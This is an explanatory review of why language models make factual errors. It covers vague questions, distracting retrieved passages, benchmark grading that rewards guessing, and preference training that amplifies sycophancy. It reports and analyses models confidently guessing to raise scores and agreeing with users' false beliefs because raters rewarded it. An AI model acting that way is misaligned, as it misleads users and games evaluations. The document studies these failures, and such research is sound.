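# Underspecified prompts, noisy retrieval and fluency-optimised fine-tuning as causes of factual errors in language models

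## Factual errors and three suspected causes

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage continues. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Some of their answers to factual questions are false, and a false answer often reads like a true one. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular assistants what PGGB stands for. Each gave a different wrong answer, and none declined to answer or asked where the letters came from.

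Researchers have proposed many causes of factual errors in language models. Three recur: the prompt left out something the model needed, a search tool returned unhelpful text, or the model's training rewarded long, agreeable or confident answers.

A question about Abraham Lincoln's date of birth, 12 February 1809, can show all three causes. If a user asks only "When was this president born?", with no name and no earlier conversation, the model may answer for George Washington and reply "1732", without indicating that it has picked a president. If the user names Lincoln but a search tool adds a sentence about his eldest son, Robert, the model may copy the son's birth year. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) gives such a sentence, which dates Robert's birth to 1 August 1843. The model may answer 1843 because the sentence is true, concerns a Lincoln and contains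 a birth date. Finally, even without that sentence, a model whose training rewarded agreement may confirm 1811 if the user asks about Lincoln and mentions believing he was born that year.

A current model would probably answer all three versions correctly because the fact about Lincoln is so famous. If the question were about an obscure person, each of the three causes could lead to an error. In each case the user would see a wrong year in a plain sentence, and nobody could tell from the year alone which cause produced it.

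### What counts as a factual error

A factual error is a false claim about the world that a model makes in an answer. Researchers more often use the term "hallucination", which also covers several other things.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, distinguish factual errors from hallucinations. They judge factuality against the world, and hallucination against the model's training data or the text in its prompt. In one of their examples, a model whose training data end in September 2023 says in late 2024 that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. This is a factual error, since the Paris Games had already taken place, but it agrees with the training data and so is not a hallucination by their definition. In another example, a document places the 2024 Games on Mars, the user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. This is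 a hallucination because it departs from the document, but it is not a factual error, since the Games did take place in Paris.

Other papers define hallucination differently. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts conflicts with the user's input, with the model's own earlier text and with world knowledge. Only the third category is close to factual error, and it also includes claims that nobody can verify. *HalluScore* (2026) labels a wrong answer a "hallucination" only if the model presents it as fact, and an "error" if the model expresses doubt. Under that rule, a change in training that only made wrong answers more tentative would lower the hallucination rate without reducing the number of false claims. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare without first checking how each paper defines hallucination.

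An answer to an underspecified question may also look like a factual error without being one. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) takes its title from a question in a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. The answer in the key is Manchester City, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered Leicester City. The question includes no season or measure of wealth, and "championship" could mean England's top football division or the one below it, which is called the Championship. Leicester City may be the right answer under one of these readings, but the grader still marks it wrong.

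Such a question is underspecified: it lacks information needed to fix one intended answer. Huang and colleagues distinguish four ways in which this happens.

| What the question leaves open | Example |
|---|---|
| A necessary component | What's the capital? (Of which country?) |
| The meaning of a word or name | When did the Giants last reach the playoffs? (Football or baseball?) |
| The perspective or level of detail | When did the First World War break out? (Politically or militarily?) |
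| The standard of judgement | Which smartwatches are best? (By what measure?) |

An ambiguous question, such as the Giants question, is one form of underspecification, because its words allow two or more distinct readings. A false-premise question instead assumes something untrue. For example, Bang and colleagues requested information about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist. Their request leaves nothing out, and adding detail would not give it a true answer.

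### Confidence in words and in probabilities

Overconfidence means confidence that exceeds accuracy. But "confidence" can refer to the wording of an answer or to a number in the computation behind it.

Stated confidence is the certainty expressed in a model's wording, and it is the only kind of confidence an ordinary user sees. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, sort it into three levels: hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally", and by default any plain declarative sentence) and assertive ("definitely").

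The number comes from the probabilities that a model assigns, at each step in producing text, to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026) imagine a sentence about what the Bank of Canada will do to interest rates, where the model gives "raise" a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1 as the next word. The finished sentence may be an unqualified prediction of a rise, even though the alternatives had a combined probability of 0.4. A user can also ask the model to rate its own answer on a scale from 0 to 1, but that rating is also generated text and need not match the token probabilities.

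Token probabilities can make a model look uncertain when several wordings would be correct. For example, a model may divide its probability between "1809" and "February" as the first word of a reply about Lincoln's birth date, though either could begin a correct answer. Some methods therefore sample several answers and group them by meaning before measuring the spread. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* that some papers use "uncertainty" and "confidence" interchangeably, while others use "confidence" only for a single response.

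Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy over many answers. If a model is well calibrated, then of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence, 80% are right. A common measure, the expected calibration error, sorts n answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (size of bin ÷ n) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Suppose one bin has a mean confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.75. The gap is 0.17, and if the bin holds a tenth of all answers, it adds 0.017 to the total. Because the formula takes the absolute gap, an underconfident model and an overconfident one can get the same score, so showing overconfidence requires reporting the direction of the gap as well. A plain count of wrong answers doesn't show overconfidence either. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) criticises such counts for not distinguishing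 wrong answers given with high confidence from wrong answers given with appropriate doubt.

### How developers build an assistant, and where each cause enters

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives high probability to whichever token comes next in a very large body of text. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the target as a plausible continuation rather than a true one. When the model has no answer to draw on, the most likely continuation is still a fluent sentence.

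The developer then trains the model to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training usually follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their ratings, then trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. Both methods train the assistant on human approval, and a rater who fails to spot a false date may well prefer the answer that contains it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes reward models as imperfect proxies for truthfulness that can favour plausible-sounding responses.

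After training, a model's parameters normally stay fixed and only the prompt changes. The prompt contains the user's question, any standing instructions and, in retrieval-augmented generation, documents fetched by a search step. Ideally these give sufficient context, meaning enough text to answer the question, but often they do not. For a question about Lincoln's birthday, a retrieved passage about coral reefs is irrelevant. The sentence about his son is a distracting passage, because it lacks the answer but draws the model towards a wrong one. Amiraz and colleagues treat distraction as a matter of degree that depends on the question, the passage and the model.

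Underspecification arises in the user's prompt, noisy retrieval at the search step, and rewards for style during supervised fine-tuning or preference training. Gaps in what the model learned during pretraining underlie all three. Published taxonomies sometimes disagree about where a cause belongs. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists an "overly confirmatory tendency" among prompt-related causes, while *A practical risk framework for large language model use* traces sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false beliefs, stated or implied, to fine-tuning. Both placements are defensible, because the habit comes from training but produces an error only when a prompt contains a false belief.

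"Fluency-optimised" is the vaguest of the three labels. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025) blames optimisation that prioritises fluency and coherence over factual precision, and *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* blames objectives that reward fluent answers over calibrated abstention. Neither description specifies a training step, and both would fit pretraining alone. When people apply the label to fine-tuning, they may mean a reward for length, for agreement or for an assured tone. These don't always occur together, since a long answer can be full of hedges.

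Rewards for length, agreement and an assured tone should do different kinds of damage. A longer answer is more likely to contain an error, even if each claim is just as reliable. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false, an answer with one claim contains an error 5% of the time, and an answer with twenty claims does 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). A reward for agreement can replace a true claim with the user's false one. A reward for an assured tone might leave the claims unchanged and remove only the warnings that they could be wrong.

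### Counting errors when a model may decline

A model can abstain from answering a question by declining or asking for clarification. When a question refers only to "this president", the best reply is to ask for the president's name. Because a model can abstain, measuring its errors requires two numbers. Coverage is the share of questions the model attempts, and selective risk is the share of those attempts that are wrong.

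Suppose a model receives 100 questions, answers 80 and gets 20 of those wrong. Its coverage is 80%, and its selective risk, the share of its answers that are wrong, is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. Multiplying the two gives the share of all questions that end in a wrong answer, which is 20%. Now suppose the same 100 questions are given with less information, and the model answers only 50 and gets 18 wrong. Selective risk rises to 36%, but the share of all questions that end in a wrong answer falls to 18%. Depending on the measure used, it would be true to report that vague questions made the model less reliable or that they led to slightly fewer false answers. Plain accuracy can't show this difference because it counts abstentions as failures, just like wrong answers, and so rewards guessing.

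### Why a correlation cannot name the cause

Hard questions tend to be hard in several ways at once. A question about a minor official in a small town is likely to be loosely worded, because the person asking knows little about the subject. The search step finds few good pages on it. The pretraining data also included few sentences about it, so the model has little information to use, and its training strongly pushes it to produce something that sounds right.

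Suppose a model errs on 60% of obscure questions and 10% of familiar ones, whether or not the question is vague. If 80 of 100 vague questions are obscure, the model gets 50 wrong (48 obscure, 2 familiar). If only 20 of 100 clear questions are obscure, it gets 20 wrong (12 obscure, 8 familiar). The model errs two and a half times as often on vague questions, although vagueness causes none of the difference. Obscurity is a confounder here, a factor that is associated with the suspected cause and affects the outcome by itself.

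Statistical adjustment can only account for confounders that have been measured. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) relates many query features to hallucination risk at once and adjusts for each query's dataset, but questions within a dataset can still differ in difficulty. Sadi and colleagues object that observational studies cannot separate the effect of missing information from that of question difficulty.

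An experimenter can separate the three causes by changing one factor while keeping the item, the knowledge available to the model and the scoring fixed. To test underspecified prompts, Sadi and colleagues shorten a question about which tribe Geronimo led to "Of which tribe was this chief?" and keep the same answer key, so each item serves as its own control. Huang and colleagues do the reverse, adding the missing details to vague questions. To test retrieval, the experimenter changes the passage but keeps the question and the model the same. For training, a clean comparison would use two copies of one starting model, trained on the same facts and differing only in what the training rewarded.

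It is hard to change one suspected cause while keeping everything else fixed. Details added to a question may also hint at the answer, which changes the knowledge available to the model. If Geronimo's name is removed from a question about which people he belonged to, a model that answers "Lakota" is correct about Sitting Bull, so an answer key that lists "Apache" partly tests whether the model guessed the intended chief. Rewarding assured answers may also make them longer, which gives a grader more claims to check and possibly mark wrong.

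The causes can also interact, meaning that their joint effect differs from what their separate effects predict. For example, missing details alone might add 10 percentage points of error and a distracting passage alone might also add 10, while the two together add 35. A vague question can itself cause bad retrieval, because the search uses the same few words. To measure the full effect of vagueness, an experiment has to rerun the search for each version of the question, since holding the passages fixed leaves out the errors caused by worse retrieval.

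## What the formal arguments predict

An experiment that changes one cause at a time is easier to judge if we know roughly how large an effect to expect. Probability theory provides such an estimate for missing information in a question, for grading that rewards guesses, and for training on human approval. All three derivations make simplifying assumptions, and none describes how a distracting passage misleads a model, although the grading argument has consequences for retrieval.

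### A question with two readings

Suppose a question has two readings with different answers, and a model would answer either one correctly 90% of the time if the user spelled it out. The user has one reading in mind but leaves out the detail that would fix it. The model answers the intended reading 60% of the time and the other reading 40% of the time, and never asks which one the user meant. Its accuracy against the intended answer is

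0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

The model has lost no knowledge, yet its accuracy has fallen from 90% to about 54%. (The figure is approximate because a mistaken answer to the other reading could happen to match the intended answer.)

Most of the 46% the grader marks wrong are true answers to the other reading (0.4 × 0.9 = 36%). The remaining 10% of all answers are false on the reading the model used, the same share as for a clear question. Whether the 36% mislead anyone depends on their wording. If the answer names Washington, a user who meant Lincoln can see the mix-up, but a bare "1732" leaves that user with a false belief.

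The calculation assumes that vague wording affects only which reading the model chooses. In practice, the missing name might also have helped the model recall the fact, in which case accuracy would be below 54%. The calculation also assumes that the model answers only one reading and that the grader accepts only one. Accuracy would be 90% if the grader accepted either reading, and asking the user for the missing detail would avoid the loss. With five equally likely readings instead of two, accuracy would drop to 18%.

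### Why pretraining produces errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that pretraining produces factual errors and that the usual way of grading models then helps preserve them. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

Their argument about pretraining compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a yes-or-no test in which half the items are true statements from the training data and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can serve as a test-taker: count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods. If V is the number of valid statements, then

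error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and those statements' share of the training text.

The factor of 2 arises because each falsehood above the threshold makes up only 1/(2E) of the test items, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/E. True statements below the threshold also lead to errors. If δ is small, the model assigns statements below the threshold about the same total probability as the training text does. The true statements there can receive only a little of that probability (at most V/E), so the rest goes to falsehoods.

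A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. A model that misjudges 10% of the test items must then give false answers at a rate of at least 19.5% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions of the training text.

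Birthdays also follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala had already argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that models which predict text well should produce falsehoods even under ideal conditions. The later paper extends their result to prompts and to models that can abstain. For arbitrary facts, the error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If that share is 20%, a pretrained model should be wrong on at least about 20% of such facts. The exact bound subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This term is about 0.005 for a billion examples, but 0.9 for ten thousand, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

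This fits the fact that models rarely get a country's capital wrong. It fits less well with references to books and articles, which models often invent even though publications tend to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues point out that a lower bound allows for additional errors, and suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store a list of titles. That reply is reasonable, but it means that rarity alone does not predict how often a model will get a fact wrong.

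### Why grading rewards guesses

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a positive expected score, so abstaining is never the best choice. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains factual errors.

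They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t, and that a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points while abstaining costs nothing. If the model's answer has probability c of being right, its expected score is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when the model's confidence c is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 version misprints it as 2, and the *Nature* version has 3.) At a confidence of 0.4, answering would score 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points on average, so the model should abstain.

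The table below gives the expected score from answering at several thresholds. The middle column uses the 54% from the two-readings example, and the last column uses the 90% for the same question with nothing left out.

| Threshold t | Penalty | Confidence 0.4 | Confidence 0.54 | Confidence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.40 | −0.84 | 0.60 |
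| 0.9 | 9 | −5.00 | −3.60 | 0.00 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the model should answer the complete question and decline the vague one, or ask what the user meant. With no penalty, it should answer both.

Applying the rule to vague questions goes slightly beyond what the paper discusses. Kalai and colleagues exclude ambiguous questions from their definition of error. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Nobody can judge that answer from the prompt and response alone. But their proof about guessing allows the model to be uncertain about which answer the grader will accept, and not knowing which meaning the user intended is one source of that uncertainty.

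SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how grading affects rankings. Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini, a later OpenAI model, answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the prompt stated that there was no penalty for errors, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining questions. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. GPT-5-mini had the same parameters both times, so its low error rate under the ordinary prompt came from declining questions rather than from greater knowledge.

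### How far the grading argument goes

This argument explains why a model might guess whenever it is unsure, but not what made it unsure. A missing detail, an irrelevant passage and an obscure fact would all lower c, with the same effect in the formula. Kalai and colleagues point out that if retrieval fails to produce a confident answer, accuracy-based grading still rewards a guess.

A distracting passage can instead raise the model's confidence in a wrong answer. If the sentence about Robert Lincoln leads a model to give 1843 a probability of 0.8, the model would answer even at a threshold of 0.75, and the penalty would not prevent the error. Better scoring should therefore help more with vague questions and irrelevant passages than with distracting ones.

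The argument also does not fully explain how models come to guess. Benchmarks usually measure a model after training, and a score changes the model only if developers act on it. Kalai and colleagues reply that developers use scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, so the scores shape models indirectly. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

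The *Nature* version does add an experiment, but it tests whether a scoring rule favours a safeguard, not whether the rule changes what a model learns. Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice, and the model abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors for all four models. It also reduced accuracy, in Gemini's case from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the scores at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

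One result from this experiment counts against explaining the errors by incentives alone. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, even though the prompt stated the rule. They would have done better by declining every question. So the models must also have estimated their own reliability poorly or made poor use of those estimates.

InfoQ's report on the paper, *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025), mentions disagreement over what counts as a hallucination. That disagreement matters less here because the mathematics works for any set of outputs labelled as errors. Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim that hallucinations are inevitable by describing a system that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise replies "I don't know". This system never hallucinates,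 but their bound does not apply to it because its output does not match the distribution of ordinary text.

Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge practical limits. Users rarely state a confidence threshold, and some errors do more harm than others, as a wrong capacity limit for a lift matters more than a made-up acronym. Sorting answers into correct, wrong and abstaining also doesn't account for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1809".

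### How a reward for agreement changes a model

Preference training acts more directly, because the reward changes the model's parameters. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the conditions under which this training makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief.

They begin from a standard description of the training goal, which is to earn a high reward while staying close to the base model, the model as it was before preference training. A number β sets how much the reward counts relative to staying close. The ideal solution gives each answer y the probability

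trained(y) = base(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

where r(y) is the answer's reward and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the base model agrees with the false belief in 20% of its answers, and every agreeing answer earns 1 point more than every answer that corrects the user. Training multiplies the weight of the agreeing answers by exp(β), so the new agreement rate is

0.2 × exp(β) / (0.2 × exp(β) + 0.8)

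This gives 40% at β = 1 and 65% at β = 2. If the base model agrees only 1% of the time, the rate at β = 1 is 2.7%.

The general theorem does not assume a fixed gap in reward. Agreement rises exactly when it covaries positively with exp(βr) across the base model's answers, meaning that agreeing answers have a higher weight on average. When each answer either agrees or doesn't, the change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the base rate of agreement. This factor is 0.16 for a base rate of 20% and about 0.01 for 1%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect nearly vanishes where the base model is confident regardless of what the user believes.

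That protection holds only when training pressure is moderate. In the same example, β = 5 would raise a base rate of 1% to 60%. The protection also applies only to the change in percentage points. An increase from 1% to 2.7% is proportionally larger than one from 20% to 40%.

When β is large, an audit that compares only average rewards could wrongly predict whether training increases agreement, because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest rewards. Suppose that corrections all earn 0, while 90% of agreeing answers earn −0.5 and the other 10% earn 3. Agreeing answers then earn less on average (−0.15), and training at β = 0.1 slightly reduces agreement. At β = 1, however, training raises agreement from 20% to 39%.

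The theorem holds for any measurable behaviour in an answer, including length or an assured tone. If raters prefer assured answers, the same calculation predicts more of them. It does not predict more false claims unless the base model's assured answers are more likely to be false than its other answers.

### How raters' preferences enter the reward

Developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model to turn raters' choices into rewards. In this model, a 1-point difference means that raters prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. The gap in the example above therefore means that raters choose agreement over correction in roughly three out of four comparisons.

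Shapira and colleagues show that only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer can produce a gap in average reward between the two kinds of answer. They define rater bias as the average log-odds of preferring agreement in those comparisons. If the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, agreement earns more on average whenever this bias is positive. If it can't, the bias must also outweigh the reward model's error.

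Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward, because a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs, but only 1% of the time in the remaining tenth. They choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds of choosing it are slightly negative, and so is the gap in average reward.

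Raters might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions are a worse problem when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers. They did not test this, but a developer could by giving the same prompts and answers to independent raters.

### Best-of-N and the agreement penalty

Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that the resulting change in agreement equals N times the covariance between agreement and U^(N−1). Here U is an answer's reward rank among the base model's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. A larger N puts more weight on the top-ranked answers.

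In an extreme case where every agreeing answer outranks every correction, the system returns a correction only if all N answers are corrections. With a base agreement rate of 20%, agreement rises to 36% for N = 2 and 59% for N = 4. This result describes the actual selection procedure, whereas the formula for training describes an ideal that a real system only approximates.

To stop training from increasing agreement, Shapira and colleagues would subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. For a single prompt, the smallest sufficient penalty is

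λ = max{0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)}

where m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(βr) for agreeing and correcting answers. In the example with a reward gap of 1, λ is exactly 1, and the agreement rate stays at 20%. Among all models that agree no more than the base model does, the penalty yields the one closest to the ordinary trained model, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

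The penalty leaves the base model's own sycophancy in place. Applying it requires knowing which prompts contain false beliefs and having a way to detect agreement. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical at scale, so the paper also derives a single average penalty. The paper tests neither version, but it cites earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

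### What the reward experiments measured

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions from sources such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

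The same figures show that correction received higher rewards than agreement on most prompts, so training on these rewards should reduce agreement on those prompts. This is compatible with earlier findings, which Kalai and colleagues cite, that preference training reduces some common misconceptions. Whether sycophancy rises overall depends on the sizes of the reward gaps and the base rates, not just on the number of prompts where agreement receives the higher reward.

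Next, the researchers split the prompts by the direction of the gap and applied best-of-N selection. As N increased, agreement rose on prompts where agreement earned the higher reward and fell on prompts where correction did. Because they changed N directly, this is causal evidence about selection. The test is modest, however, because a procedure that picks high-reward answers should pick more agreement when agreement earns high rewards. A model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than its counterpart with only supervised fine-tuning, but that comparison does not separate the effect of rewarding agreement from the effects of everything else the training rewarded.

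The experiments did not vary the raters' bias, so they did not test the first step in the chain. The theory also assumes unlimited comparison data and an optimiser that reaches the ideal solution. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real training can exploit flaws in a reward model and depart from the predicted changes.

### Predictions that experiments can check

If ambiguity only changes which reading a model answers, restoring the missing detail should return accuracy to its level on clear questions. Most answers that a grader marked wrong (36 of every 46 in the example) should also be true under another reading. If most are false under every reading, omitting the detail has done more than change which reading the model answers.

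If models guess because guessing can raise their score, stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt should make them abstain more and lower the share of their attempted answers that are wrong. The improvement should be smaller when a distracting passage has made the model confident in a wrong answer. A stronger test would train two copies of one model on the same questions, penalise errors for only one copy, and compare how often each guesses when the prompt mentions no scoring rule.

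Preference training should change agreement on each prompt in line with the reward gap, so agreement should fall where the reward favours correction. With moderate training pressure, the rise in percentage points should be largest where the base model is unsure, and small for facts that it almost always gets right. For a reward gap of 1 and β = 1, the largest rise would be from a base rate of about 38% to 62%.

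The formula also predicts an interaction between the prompt and training. Suppose a misleading passage raises agreement with a false belief from 1% to 20% in the base model and leaves the reward gap at 1. The passage alone adds 19 percentage points, and training alone at β = 1 adds 1.7. Together they should raise agreement to 40%, an increase of 39 points, compared with 21 if their separate effects simply added. The interaction disappears when agreement is measured in log-odds, because each cause then adds a fixed amount.

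## Studies of query collections and deployed systems

Some evidence about the three causes comes from observational studies. Researchers can compare the questions a model gets wrong with those it gets right, or check the answers of deployed products. A company can review what it changed before a model started to behave badly. These studies cover more questions, or more realistic conditions, than most experiments do, but each leaves at least one other explanation open.

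### Vague wording in a large collection of questions

In *What Makes a Good Query?*, William Watson, Nicole Cho and colleagues at J.P. Morgan's AI research group scored 369,837 queries on 17 linguistic features and related them to how often GPT-4o answered wrongly. The queries all come from 13 question-answering datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and similar subjects, although the paper describes them as "real-world". None of the datasets contains conversations with an assistant.

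GPT-4o may have been trained on some of these questions and their answers, so the researchers measured risk on paraphrases, which GPT-4o also wrote. They kept the first six paraphrases of each query that scored at least 0.85 for similarity to the original, and GPT-4o answered all six. They labelled a query "Safe" if none of the six answers counted as a hallucination, "Borderline" if one to three did, and "Risky" if four or more did.

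To decide whether an answer counted, the researchers combined a language model's yes-or-no verdict (weight 0.6) with two measures of overlapping wording (weights 0.3 and 0.1), and set the cut-off at 0.5. The verdict always determines the result, because the other two measures can add at most 0.4. A "hallucination" in this study is therefore an answer that a model judged to be wrong, though it may be a true answer to another reading of the question, as in the Leicester City example.

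GPT-4o also labelled the linguistic features, using a written definition and five examples for each. A query lacks specificity if it omits a needed time, place or name, has several plausible readings, or leaves the task unclear. One of the examples is "Tell me about Tesla". GPT-4o applied this label to 65,839 queries, about 18%. It labelled about 93% "answerable", meaning they have a verifiable answer in the supplied text or in widely known facts and don't ask for an opinion or a forecast.

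Watson and colleagues then fitted an ordinal regression, a statistical model for outcomes that have an order but no natural units:

log [P(Y ≤ k) / P(Y > k)] = τₖ − (β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Y is the risk level, k is a cut-off between levels, and τₖ is a constant for that cut-off. Each yes-or-no feature x is 1 if the query has it and 0 otherwise. Having a feature multiplies the odds of a higher risk level by exp(β), the odds ratio, when the other features stay the same. The model assumes this ratio is the same at both cut-offs.

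Lack of specificity has a β of 0.868 (odds ratio 2.38), and answerability has a β of −1.106 (odds ratio 0.33). If a query has a 20% chance of being Risky (odds of 1 to 4), multiplying the odds by 2.38 raises the chance to 37%, and multiplying them by 0.33 lowers it to about 8%.

Other forms of vagueness had weaker associations. The odds ratio was 1.24 for words such as "he" or "this" with nothing to refer to, and 1.10 for words with several unresolved meanings. The definition of "lacks specificity" already includes queries with several readings, so it may have absorbed part of the effect of double meanings. This makes it harder to conclude from these figures that missing details matter more than double meanings.

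These ratios come from a version of the regression that includes only linguistic features. It does not adjust for the dataset or for whether the model had a passage to read, although 8% of queries with a passage were Risky, compared with 45% of open-ended queries without one. If vague queries were more common in the harder formats, some of the 2.38 ratio would be due to format. In a second version that adjusts for dataset and format, lack of specificity was still associated with higher risk. The direction of the association also held when the researchers left out any single dataset.

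Individual coefficients are hard to interpret when features overlap. GPT-4o's label of complex clauses in a query was associated with higher risk (odds ratio 1.76), while a grammar program's count of the clauses was associated with lower risk (0.77). It is hard to see how both could be effects of sentence structure.

### Checking whether similar questions exist

The researchers also checked whether the collection contained comparable queries with and without each feature. They estimated each query's propensity, the probability that it would have the feature given its other features, its dataset and its format. A query with a propensity near 0 or 1 is of little use for comparison, because almost all similar queries lack the feature or almost all have it.

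For lack of specificity, 81% of queries had a propensity between 0.05 and 0.95, so the researchers could compare vague queries with otherwise similar specific ones. Lack of specificity raised the chance of a Risky result by 21 percentage points when they gave more weight to queries whose label was unexpected, and by 20 points when they compared queries within ten bands of similar propensity.

The share was only 34% for answerability, and the researchers reported no such estimate. A query's other labels, especially whether the user's intention is clear, often predict whether it is answerable. More data would also not solve the problem of rewriting unanswerable questions. Someone can add a date to a vague question and keep its intended answer, but making "Will Stock X crash next month?" answerable means asking a different question.

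The 20-point estimate is more informative than the odds ratio because it accounts for dataset and format, but it is unclear what it measures. Based on the paper's description of the method, the outcome could be either the observed Risky label or the regression's predicted probability of that label. If the estimates use the predicted probability, they partly repeat the regression's own assumptions.

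The main rival explanation is that vague questions tend to concern obscure facts. The features include rare words, named people and places, and specialist subjects, but none measures how often the relevant fact appeared in GPT-4o's training data. Neither the regression nor the propensity comparison can therefore adjust for that frequency.

GPT-4o labelled the queries it answered, so a question it misinterprets might get both a "lacks specificity" label and a wrong answer. Watson and colleagues expect labelling mistakes to weaken the associations, which is right if the mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the answers. If the same misinterpretation causes both, the measured association could be too strong. Labels from people, or from an unrelated model, would help settle this, and testing other models would show whether the result is specific to GPT-4o.

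The researchers describe their evidence as quasi-causal at best, but they still recommend adding a time, place or name to vague queries. The advice is sensible and takes little effort to follow, though they didn't test it by rewriting queries to be more specific and measuring the change.

### How often search-backed products make errors

The closest observational evidence on retrieval comes from audits, in which people put questions to a finished product and check what it returns. Two large audits cover legal research tools in 2024 and news answers in 2025.

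Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested products that search legal databases before they answer. A Thomson Reuters executive had claimed that retrieval in one of these products "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the tests, so that they couldn't choose questions based on the results. The set contained 80 general research questions, 70 about particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 30 about simple facts of cases, and 22 with false premises.

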